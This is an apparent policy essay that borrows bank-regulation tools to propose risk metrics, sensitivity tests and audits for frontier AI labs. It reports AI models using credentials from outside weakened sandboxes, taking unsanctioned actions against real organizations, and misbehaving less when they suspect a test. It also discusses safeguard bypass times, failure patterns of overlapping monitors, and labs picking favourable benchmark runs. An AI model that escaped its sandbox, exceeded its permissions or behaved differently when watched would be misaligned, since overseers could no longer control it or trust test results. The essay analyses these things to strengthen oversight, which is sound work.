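Hours of testing measure effort rather than results. If red-teamers spend 588 weighted hours on Model X, its CRTH is 588 whether they find nothing or find fifty ways to make it leak secrets. Mehta says that a heavily tested model isn't necessarily safe and that CRTH is meant to show how much remains unknown. CRTH could mislead even for that purpose, because the lab could make up the missing 412 weighted hours with about 1,370 more hours from its own staff, who might repeat attacks they had already tried. Mehta would discount duplicated work. The measure would also need a rule for AI testers, which can run for thousands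 of hours in an afternoon.

An average such as ARS can hide an important low score. Suppose Model X scores 0.95 on short prompts and 0.29 on long tasks. If each makes up half of the test, the average is 0.62. If short prompts made up 70%, the same model would score about 0.75 and pass. A regulator could prevent this by setting the mix and requiring separate scores for each part. Evaluation awareness would be harder to deal with, since a model that recognizes the test may behave better in it than in actual use.

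Judgement also affects ECAR. The lowest plausible values for Model X give 1.65 × 10²⁵, so the top of the range is almost four times the bottom. The 17 banks that valued identical portfolios differed by about as much. Mehta borrows the Basel Committee's answers to that problem: standard tables for assigning *A* and *R*, publication of the lab's own ECAR next to the one from the tables, and outside audits. The tables matter most, because without them two honest labs could give the same agent very different scores.

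Mehta also raises the objection that such numbers might look rigorous and so create false assurance, and answers that pilots should calibrate the metrics and could show them to be wrong. That is a reasonable research plan, but the paper contains no experiments. Until someone runs a pilot, a regulator would learn more from the inputs, such as Model X's tools, its access to the pipeline and the hours each group spent testing it, than from the scores.

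### Does an AI lab have leverage?

Dividing a lab's exposure by its capacity for control doesn't give a useful measure of leverage, and Mehta doesn't do it. In the example, dividing Model X's ECAR by its CRTH gives about 10²³ weighted operations per weighted hour, which has no usable meaning. A bank's leverage makes sense partly because both quantities are amounts of money.

An AI lab could report the cost of its worst plausible accident divided by the capital and insurance it has available to pay claims. If the accident would cost $100 billion and the lab has $20 billion, the ratio is 5. Both amounts are in dollars, so this ratio is close to real leverage, and it would interest an insurer. But money can't compensate people who are killed, and the $20 billion may not be there when victims need it, because the accident could also destroy the lab's business.

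The more promising approach is to compare the oversight a lab needs with the oversight it achieves. Chan and colleagues call the difference the oversight gap. They track changes in the need rather than its absolute level, because people disagree about how much money and research speed to give up for safety. Without an agreed level of need, a lab can't calculate the ratio of needed to achieved oversight.

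A lab could still calculate a narrower version, which could be called "review load". If its agents make 10,000 code changes in a week and people properly review 500, the review load is 20 changes for each one reviewed. The lab could count both numbers, both are in the same unit, and a rise from 20 to 60 would be worth asking about.

Review load differs from a bank's leverage because safeguards don't work like capital. Capital absorbs a loss from any cause, dollar for dollar, until it runs out, so a bank with leverage of 20 can survive losing up to 5% of its assets. A safeguard stops only particular kinds of failure, and one weakness can defeat it everywhere at once. A lab with a review load of 20 might therefore survive a thousand faulty changes or fail because of one.

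## What could an AI lab report as its sensitivity?

A review load of 20 describes a lab on an ordinary day. A sensitivity would describe how much worse things get when one named condition changes:

*S* = *R*(after the shock) − *R*(before the shock)

*R* is the quantity at risk, such as the share of test attacks a model completes or the number of harmful answers expected in a quarter. The regulator chooses both *R* and the shock in advance, and everything else stays the same. If the lab could choose the shock after seeing the results, it could pick one that hardly changed *R*.

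A bank can calculate many of its sensitivities from contracts and prices. No formula reliably predicts how an AI model will respond to a shock, so a lab would usually have to run the same test twice, once in normal conditions and once under the shock.

### Why the lab must report both values

In November 2026 Anthropic tested its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) that the company had deliberately weakened. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the older Mythos 5, according to the news site Help Net Security. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) also reported the improvement.

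This is a fair comparison of two models under the same stress, but it isn't a sensitivity, because there is no figure for an intact sandbox. Suppose Mythos 5 would have broken out of an intact sandbox in 38% of scenarios. Weakening the sandbox would then have added only one point, and the problem would be the model. If the figure for the intact sandbox were 1%, the intact sandbox would have prevented nearly all of the breakouts, and a lab that relied on it should worry about losing it.

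The difference alone isn't enough either. Rises from 1% to 11% and from 80% to 90% are both ten percentage points, but the first means eleven times as many failures.

A model's sensitivity can also be close to zero either because it can't get any further or because it has almost finished the task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) looked at how far five models got in The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built the simulation. Each model could use up to 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. The oldest model, Sonnet 4.5, and the newest, Mythos Preview, both stopped improving before they reached that limit, so extra tokens made little difference to either. Sonnet 4.5 had probably got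 as far as it could, while Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps and was the only one of the two close to taking over the network.

### More computing

Extra computing is an obvious shock to test because anyone with access to a model can usually let it work for longer. It is also the shock with the best evidence. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of cybersecurity task, measured in human working time, that models complete 80% of the time. When AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task, its estimate for the best models rose from about 2 hours to about 14 hours. This result is a sensitivity because it compares the estimate before and after a change in one condition.

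The shock was also cheap. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which covers slightly older models, runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. A lab that tested its model only at the lower limit would miss abilities that almost any criminal could afford to use. Since tokens keep getting cheaper, a regulator might do better to define the shock in dollars than in tokens.

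AISI did this earlier work with the security firm Irregular. In AISI's tests, every doubling of the token limit added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate:

success rate ≈ *a* + *b* × log₂(tokens)

The number *b* is the sensitivity to a doubling of tokens, and it could serve as a rule of thumb much as duration does for bonds. In AISI's illustration, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. That is 4.6 doublings, so *b* is about 5.4 percentage points per doubling. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found a similar pattern in longer attacks, where going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off.

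Other kinds of work respond very differently. McFadyen and colleagues raised the limit on five tests well outside cybersecurity:

| Test | Usual limit (tokens) | Higher limit | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
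| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

For the first two tests, the spread across models was almost as large as the average gain, so one model's sensitivity is a poor guide to another's.

The gains on the two software tests are small partly because the token limits started high. AISI reports that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. A regulator would therefore have to fix the starting limit as well as the size of the increase, or a lab could report a low sensitivity by choosing a high starting limit. The HealthBench result is harder to explain this way, because a 600-fold increase made almost no difference.

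Elicitation, the effort that testers put into getting a model to show its full ability, needs the same treatment. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit unlimited answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, this added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when it wasn't. A hacker gets this feedback constantly, since a break-in either works or fails, while someone planning a biology experiment may wait weeks for it. The regulator should match the feedback in the test to the kind of harm it is worried about.

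### Safeguards switched off

On December 1, 2026 AISI published results from its hardest simulated network so far. Zero Energy imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research, and its designers didn't plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

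| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in a row show that a model's success rate is high, but not that it always succeeds. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all twelve attempts about one time in 20.

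AISI ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards off and says the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on. The results therefore give only *R* after the shock. Calculating the sensitivity would require running the same test on the public version. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), OpenAI also offers approved security specialists a version that refuses less. A lab in this position could report three values of *R*, for the public version, the specialists' version and the model with no cyber safeguards.

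A setup error added an accidental shock to the test by giving the models more access at the start than AISI had intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold inside the network. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in its next version, which would show how much protection an outer defence adds. Nobody was watching the network or responding to the attack, so the results don't show whether a model could get past a security team.

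Changing two conditions at once makes a result harder to interpret. In another AISI test, Mythos 5 had internet access and no cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, or 21%, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. It could hardly have reached them without internet access, which explains how the rate could be above zero. But these runs don't show whether the usual safeguards would have reduced the rate to 20% or to 1%.

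Most attackers face safeguards that are only partly effective. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to get forbidden help with hacking, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is an improvement, but a person who is refused can try again, so a more useful measure is how long a skilled tester needs to defeat the safeguards. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI compared two models released six months apart. Its experts took about 10 minutes to get past the first model's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours to get past the second's.

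Effort is also a more realistic shock. The regulator could ask each lab what its model will do after an expert has spent 1, 10 or 100 hours attacking the safeguards. The answers would show whether the safeguards weaken gradually or fail all at once.

### Further training and lost monitors

A user who can train a model further may be able to undo its safety training or teach it new skills. OpenAI tested this in August 2025 before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models, which anyone could then download and modify. It trained the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The retrained model still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" danger level.

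The regulator could set a fixed budget, such as $10,000 of further training, and ask labs to report *R* before and after spending it. The result would matter most for models with public weights. A lab that keeps its weights private can control what training its customers do, so the figure would mainly show how much further training could worsen the consequences of a theft.

A lab could also report what would happen if it lost one layer of monitoring. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes several layers for the company's internal use of AI, including automated checks of past activity, reviews of code changes, sandboxes and filters that block actions. Suppose a lab plants 1,000 examples of bad behaviour to test two monitors, and each misses 100.

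| | Missed by both monitors | Missed after losing one | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitors miss different things | 10 | 100 | 90 |
| The monitors miss mostly the same things | 80 | 100 | 20 |

The second lab has the lower sensitivity and the worse monitoring. Its second monitor adds so little that losing it hardly matters.

Once a lab had planted the examples, this measurement would take very little extra work. The lab could take the results of a single test and ignore each monitor's alerts in turn, without switching any monitor off.

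### Ten times as many uses

A failure too rare to appear in testing can become likely once millions of people use a model. If each use has the same chance of failure, *p*, and the uses are independent, the chance of at least one failure in *n* uses is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For a failure chance of one in a million:

| Uses | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
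| 100,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | Over 99.99% |

A tenfold rise in use adds about 9 percentage points to the chance of at least one failure if the lab starts at 10,000 uses, and about 54 points if it starts at 100,000. If the lab starts at 10 million, the rise adds almost nothing, because a failure was already nearly certain. But the expected number of failures would rise from 10 to 100, so a large lab should report that number as well. For a catastrophe that must never happen, the chance of at least one failure is more informative.

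Real failures often share a cause, which violates the assumption of independence. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into real outside systems. All four happened in tests built by the same partner, after a misconfiguration connected the models to the internet.

Anthropic found the first three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which a model might have had internet access, a rate of one in 47,000. It later searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found four cases, a rate of one in 120 million. Neither rate would help much to predict the next quarter's cases, because the number depended on how often someone left a connection open by mistake.

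Shared causes also make failures happen together. Suppose uses come in batches of 1,000 that all succeed or all fail, and *p* is still one in a million. The chance of at least one failure in a million uses drops from 63%, if uses are independent, to about 0.1%, but each failed batch produces 1,000 failures. The expected number of failures is one in both cases. Attackers create another kind of dependence, because someone who finds a request that works can repeat it and tell others.

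A more basic difficulty is that the lab may not know *p*. If the true chance of failure is one in 1,000, a lab still has a 37% chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 tests. A clean result from 1,000 tests therefore can't show that failures are as rare as one in a million.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to get more information from a small test. Instead of recording only whether a query produced a bad answer, they estimated the probability that it would. A query that looks safe after one try might produce a bad answer once in 1,000 tries. If query *i* has probability *p*ᵢ, the chance of at least one bad answer from *n* queries is:

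1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

Most of the danger comes from the few worst queries, and a larger set of queries will usually contain a worse one. Jones and colleagues found that each time the number of queries rises tenfold, the logarithm of the worst query's probability of producing a bad answer shrinks toward zero by roughly the same proportion. Suppose that probability is 0.1% for the worst of 100 queries and 1% for the worst of 1,000. The base-10 logarithm has gone from −3 to −2, so it has shrunk by a third. Shrinking it by a third again gives about −1.33, or 4.6%, for the worst of 10,000 queries, and the next step gives 13% for the worst of 100,000.

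The researchers tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 900 queries to forecast the worst result among 90,000, and 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all forecasts of the worst query, the method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Forecasts of the chance of at least one specific bad output were typically wrong by a factor of about 20 when based on 1,000 queries.

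An estimate with an error that large would be unacceptable in a bank's accounts, but it is still useful when the alternative is to report zero because no test failed. The bigger weakness is that Jones and colleagues assumed later queries would resemble the ones in the test, while real attackers change their approach when it fails. They also worked with models from 2024. AISI is now trying to solve the related problem of forecasting a model's performance with a large token budget from cheaper runs.

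### From test scores to expected harm

A rise in a test score doesn't say how many more people will suffer. SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has tried to supply the missing steps. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from simple phishing to espionage by the most capable states. For each one:

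expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Small changes in the four factors multiply. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per attacker each year | 10 | 12 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 8% |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $220,000 |
| Expected yearly harm | $10 million | $25 million |

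No factor rises by more than 60%, but the harm is two and a half times as large. The sensitivity is $15 million a year, and because it is measured in dollars per year, a regulator could add it to the sensitivities for other kinds of attack.

Murray and colleagues filled in the first column using past cases, threat reports and expert review. For the second, they asked experts how each factor would change if an AI could solve a particular task from one of two public hacking tests. The experts gave a best guess, a highest and lowest plausible value, and their confidence in that range. They then discussed their answers and estimated again. A computer drew thousands of combinations of values from these ranges to produce a spread of possible harm.

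The work was too slow to repeat for every scenario. Nine of the 43 experts the team approached covered one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company. For all nine scenarios, the team had a language model play five different experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of late 2025 raised the estimated harm. In the other two, the estimate fell, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the original data and so excluded the worst outcomes. Because the method can turn an increase into a decrease this way, it isn't ready to be used for setting legal duties.

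The scenario with both human and simulated experts gives a better idea of the uncertainty. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were sometimes 70% lower. Because these gaps also multiplied, the humans' estimate of the increase in harm could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. The humans also disagreed with one another, especially about what the hardest test tasks would mean for the number of attackers and the damage they did. Their average estimate was higher than three-quarters of the simulated outcomes, because a few outcomes were extremely bad.

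Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but they argue that publishing numbers lets experts see where they disagree, which a label such as "moderate risk" does not. That is a good reason for labs to report each factor and its range along with the total.

This method also can't distinguish between models that solve every task in the two hacking tests. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) aims to extend the approach to biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control, but most of its testing has been on cyberattacks. The other risks have far fewer past cases from which to estimate a starting figure.

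### Where small shocks mislead

An attack usually needs every step to work, so one hard step can make the whole attack unlikely to succeed. In a five-step attack, for example, an attacker might have a 90% chance of completing each of the first four steps and a 1% chance of completing the last.

| Change | Chance that the whole attack succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | 0.7% |
| The four easy steps rise from 90% to 99% | 1.0% |
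| The hard step rises from 1% to 50% | 33% |

A lab that tested a small shock might see only the first change and report that its model was hardly sensitive. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) suggests that navigating a large codebase could be such a bottleneck. The simulated experts in SaferAI's study similarly expected AI to help little with attacks on large infrastructure until it could write sophisticated exploits.

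For example, no model that AISI tested on The Last Ones could finish it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A lab that raised the token limit from 10 million to 20 million would have reported a sensitivity of zero, even though another 10 million could have made the difference between failure and a complete takeover.

A regulator can get early warning from a rise in the number of attack steps a model completes, even while the number of complete attacks is still zero. In AISI's first tests of Mythos Preview, the model finished the whole attack in three of ten attempts but completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. The step count is a less reliable warning if all the remaining steps depend on one skill that the model lacks.

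A new model can also make the old measurements useless. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, never solved Zero Energy. By November AISI was testing a successor that solved it every time. AISI says Sol might have succeeded with more tokens, more time or different prompts, so testing with a large enough shock might have given some warning. Anthropic's August risk report lists among its limitations that capabilities "might change suddenly with scale". A lab would have to measure its sensitivities again for each major model, and a quarterly filing could still be out of date within weeks.

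"Risk Topography" dealt with uneven responses by asking for several sizes of each shock. AI labs could likewise report results at several token limits, such as 1 million, 10 million and 100 million. A regulator could also ask, as in a reverse stress test, for the smallest token limit at which a model completes a given attack half the time. If that limit fell from 500 million tokens for one model to 50 million for the next, the regulator would have a warning even though both models scored zero at 10 million.

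## How could anyone check the numbers a lab reports?

A lab's figure can be too low because the lab preferred a low figure, or because its model behaved better in the test than it does in use. Bank regulators have decades of experience with the first problem, but finance has no close equivalent of the second because a bond doesn't behave differently when someone measures it.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

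METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic shows how far an outside check can currently go. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working there from August 12 to October 29, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on training, staffing and the benchmark scores of unreleased models, but didn't ask to try those models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

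METR's main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR used it to compare progress since October 2025 with progress between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Recent speed as a multiple of the earlier speed |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analyzing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
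| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement, using redacted evidence too | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up.

Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public. To avoid helping competitors, it removed key evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Readers can therefore see a range of 1.1 to 2.9, but they have to trust METR that the redacted evidence points to about 2. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as a condition of access, but wants Congress to see the full report and supports a proposal to subpoena Anthropic.

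Midway through the work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. A lab can do this when the check is voluntary, whereas a bank can't cancel an examination by its regulators.

Outsiders can still test whether the published figures fit together. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much faster Anthropic's researchers would have to be working. She is at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted report. Her reasoning goes:

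1. Progress depends on both computing and better algorithms. If computing grows at its old rate, doubling the overall pace requires algorithms to improve perhaps two to three times as fast.
2. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' work and experiments, in roughly equal importance. If only the work speeds up, it has to speed up by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out, which raises the figure to perhaps 10.

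In an informal poll, Anthropic's staff put their speed-up at about 12 times, which matches Cotra's estimate. The match is weak evidence, because Cotra's estimate could be much higher or lower under other reasonable assumptions and the staff voted with emoji reactions. But a regulator with figures from several labs could run many checks of this kind and investigate any large mismatches.

### Not yet a factor of 2

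In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, which was less definite (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). There, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought it more likely to be too high than too low, but also said that the overall speed-up might plausibly have passed 2. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR thought readers would have learned more if Anthropic had called this roughly 2 instead of less than 2.

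The number 2 mattered because Anthropic's safety policy uses a doubling of the pace of progress as a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

The public sentence was not clearly false, since 1.97 is less than 2. The closest case in finance is from April 2012, when JPMorgan gave investors a VaR figure without mentioning the new model behind it. In both cases the company left out information that would have changed how people read the number. A form that required the central estimate and its range, instead of which side of a threshold the lab was on, would have made this omission harder.

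### The best of 27 attempts

A lab can also run many tests and publish only the result it likes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues studied Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. They found that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. The site's operators disputed parts of the paper.

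Suppose all 27 versions are equally good and luck scatters their scores with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will then be about 20 points too high on average. A bank that ran 27 VaR models and reported the lowest figure would make its risk look smaller in the same way. The bias shrinks if the site collects fresh votes on the chosen version, because luck in the first votes won't carry over to the new ones.

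Fresh votes help only if the lab releases the version it tested. Meta promoted Llama 4 with the score of an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the version it released ranked far lower. This resembles Lehman's window dressing, in which the reported balance sheet existed for only a few days. Singh and colleagues also found that training on data from the site could raise a model's score on similar questions. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which may still affect comparisons between labs. When METR included all developers' models, its estimate of Anthropic's speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4. One of METR's two explanations was that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

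In tests for dangerous abilities, a lab would want a low score, and it could get one by trying less hard to bring out the model's abilities. Medical researchers faced similar temptations, and many now have to register a trial before it starts. A lab could likewise tell the regulator in advance which version of the model it will test, how, and how many times, and then report every run.

### A model that suspects a test

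In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). This recognition is called evaluation awareness. If *q* is the share of test cases in which a model suspects a test, the failure rate that the lab reports is:

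reported rate = *q* × (rate when it suspects) + (1 − *q*) × (rate when it doesn't)

Suppose two models never misbehave when they suspect a test and misbehave 25% of the time when they don't.

| | Suspects a test | Reported failure rate | Failure rate when unsuspecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 50% of cases | 12.5% | 25% |
| Newer model | 96% of cases | 1% | 25% |

The reported rate falls by more than 90%, although the newer model is no safer when it believes its work is real. This distortion could be worse than the errors in banks' VaR, which affected comparisons between banks more than trends within a single bank. Evaluation awareness can change with each new model, so it can also distort the trend within a single lab.

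The 96% figure doesn't measure how much the suspicion changed the model's behaviour. A model that suspects a test might behave as it otherwise would, or it might behave worse because it thinks nothing in the test is real. The lab could report only the cases where the model showed no suspicion, but that would leave only 40 of 1,000. If the true failure rate were 7%, the lab would still have about a 5% chance of seeing no failures in 40 cases. Those 40 might also be unusual, and the model may have suspected a test in some of them without writing it down.

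Researchers have tried the more direct approach of finding and suppressing the pattern inside a model that corresponds to suspecting it is being tested. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. A lab could report the failure rates before and after suppression as a sensitivity. The method is imperfect because suppressing the pattern may change other things about the model.

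Monitoring real use would avoid the problem of artificial tests, but it may become less reliable. Monitors typically review an AI agent's actions and the reasoning text it writes while planning them. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than they had expected. If a lab's incident count falls, the regulator will also need to know whether the lab's monitors still work as well as before.

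### Writing the method down

Readers can't judge a test result without knowing how the lab got it. In *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations*, Choong, Greene and colleagues (2026), from the US standards agency NIST and Carnegie Mellon University, say reporting is highly inconsistent, partly because no international standard for it has been widely adopted. They want testers to explain what they did and why they made each choice, and think this is possible even where the data must stay secret.

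STREAM, a standard that Tegan McCaslin and colleagues published in 2025, is more specific. It covers tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. Labs that follow it report details such as how they scored the answers, how they elicited the model's abilities and how human experts performed. They also explain how they got from the score to their conclusion about danger, which reports often leave out. The AI safety writer Zach Stein-Perlman reviewed reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in 2025, without using STREAM, and concluded that most of the test results didn't support the labs' claims.

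A reporting standard can expose some mistakes, but finding others requires access to the raw data, as METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report shows. Anthropic had argued, partly from a staff survey, that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but considered the evidence inadequate. The survey had too few respondents and its questions were too coarse, which a reader could spot if the lab published its method. But Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no", and someone had to compare the summary with the actual responses to find that error.

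### Outside tests, random dates and averages

If an outside body ran the same tests on every lab's models, labs could no longer choose the easiest test or the luckiest run. The tester would also have to confirm that it had the right model, for example by comparing a digital fingerprint of the weights it tested with that of the weights used to serve customers. The tester would need more than access. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, also stresses expertise and repeatable tests, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

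But common tests could make evaluation awareness worse. Reusing the same questions every quarter makes results easy to compare, but it also makes the questions easier for a model to recognize, especially if they leak into its training data. The outside body could keep some questions fixed to measure the trend and replace the rest each quarter. If scores were much better on the old questions than on the new ones, the trend would be suspect.

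Unannounced reporting dates would prevent a lab from pausing its riskiest agents just before a count. If it paused them for seven days in a 90-day quarter, a random date would fall in the pause only 8% of the time. Some tests take weeks, so the regulator could order the lab to save a copy of its model and access settings on the chosen date and test that copy later.

Averages work for quantities that a lab can count continuously, such as running agents, but they can hide a dangerous peak. A lab that runs 1,000 agents for 89 days and 50,000 for one day averages about 1,540, so it should report the maximum as well. Averaging can't correct the results of a test that the model recognizes, because every result has the same bias.

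### Logs, penalties and whistleblowers

Raw logs let an auditor recalculate a figure under a different definition. Without them, nobody could convert between the two counts of agents in the Hugging Face attack. The lab could give the regulator a digital fingerprint of each day's logs, which would make later tampering visible. The fingerprint wouldn't reveal activity the lab never recorded. Logs of customers' conversations would also need strong privacy protection.

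The fines now in force are small for a large lab. If a lab would save $50 million by understating a risk and had a 10% chance of getting caught, the fine would have to exceed $500 million to make honesty cheaper. Even then, a regulator could penalize a false statement only if it could show that the statement was false. "Moderate risk" is hard to disprove, and "not yet by a factor of 2" may well have been true. Penalties would therefore work best for specific answers, such as the number of test runs or the date staff first used a model.

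Employees may know about an omission that no auditor thought to look for. California's SB 53 protects those who warn the authorities about catastrophic danger, but only if their job involves managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer elsewhere in the company who noticed that a filing left out a computing cluster would have to rely on more general whistleblower laws. A warning also helps only if someone acts on it. Matthew Lee, a senior vice president at Lehman, told the bank's auditor about Repo 105 in June 2008, three months before the bankruptcy, but the auditor didn't tell the board's audit committee.

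### What an auditor can vouch for

An audit can mean anything from reading a lab's report to searching its computers for signs of deception. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how much to trust an auditor's conclusion.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the conclusion can support |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly information the company provides | Claims about a particular system, if the company's information is right |
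| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer of the company's own statements | Broader claims about risks across the company |
| AAL-3 | Wider checks of systems and processes, with fewer assumptions taken on trust | Stronger claims about the company as a whole |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to test whether the company is hiding something important | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters |

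The proposal treats AAL-1 as the best current practice as of January 2026 and recommends AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading labs. Nobody can yet audit a lab at the top two levels. A regulator that required a signed audit today would get some protection against careless mistakes but little against a lab determined to deceive it.

METR's work at Anthropic had some features of AAL-2, since it drew on private data about the whole research effort. But the terms have varied from one review to the next:

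| Work | What METR could see | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the August report's section on misalignment, published in October | Only the internal version of the report | Could veto or redact; did neither |
| Assessment of research speed, published in November | Internal data and staff interviews | Could redact non-public information; removed most of the strongest evidence |
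| Arrangement announced on October 15 | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | No veto; can redact only certain categories |

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight. Anthropic redacted nothing from it, even though it had more power to redact than in the later work. The number of redactions is thus a poor measure of an auditor's independence, because a company has little to remove from a report by an auditor who saw very little.

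Dmytro Sizov (2026) reports on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA that, under the new arrangement, METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. Permitted redactions include customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Redacting architecture details could still hide some important evidence.

An accurate audit can also go out of date within days or weeks. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors list the conditions each conclusion depends on, and that the conclusion lapse when those conditions no longer hold. For instance, a conclusion that assumed agents couldn't deploy code by themselves would lapse when the lab let them. Auditors would periodically review slow-changing matters such as governance, investigate after major releases or incidents, and use automated checks for settings that change every day.

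The auditors need checking too. The proposal would make them disclose financial ties, require a waiting period before people move between labs and audit firms, and create a body to accredit auditors and remove those who do poor work. The model for this body is the board that has overseen American accounting firms since the Enron scandal. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess.

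A reviewer needs more than financial independence if the lab decides who gets access. Anthropic has compared METR's new role to that of the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but those examiners have a legal right to be there. METR acknowledges that it could lose future access to companies if it criticizes redactions.

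## What would a standard filing contain, and what would it trigger?

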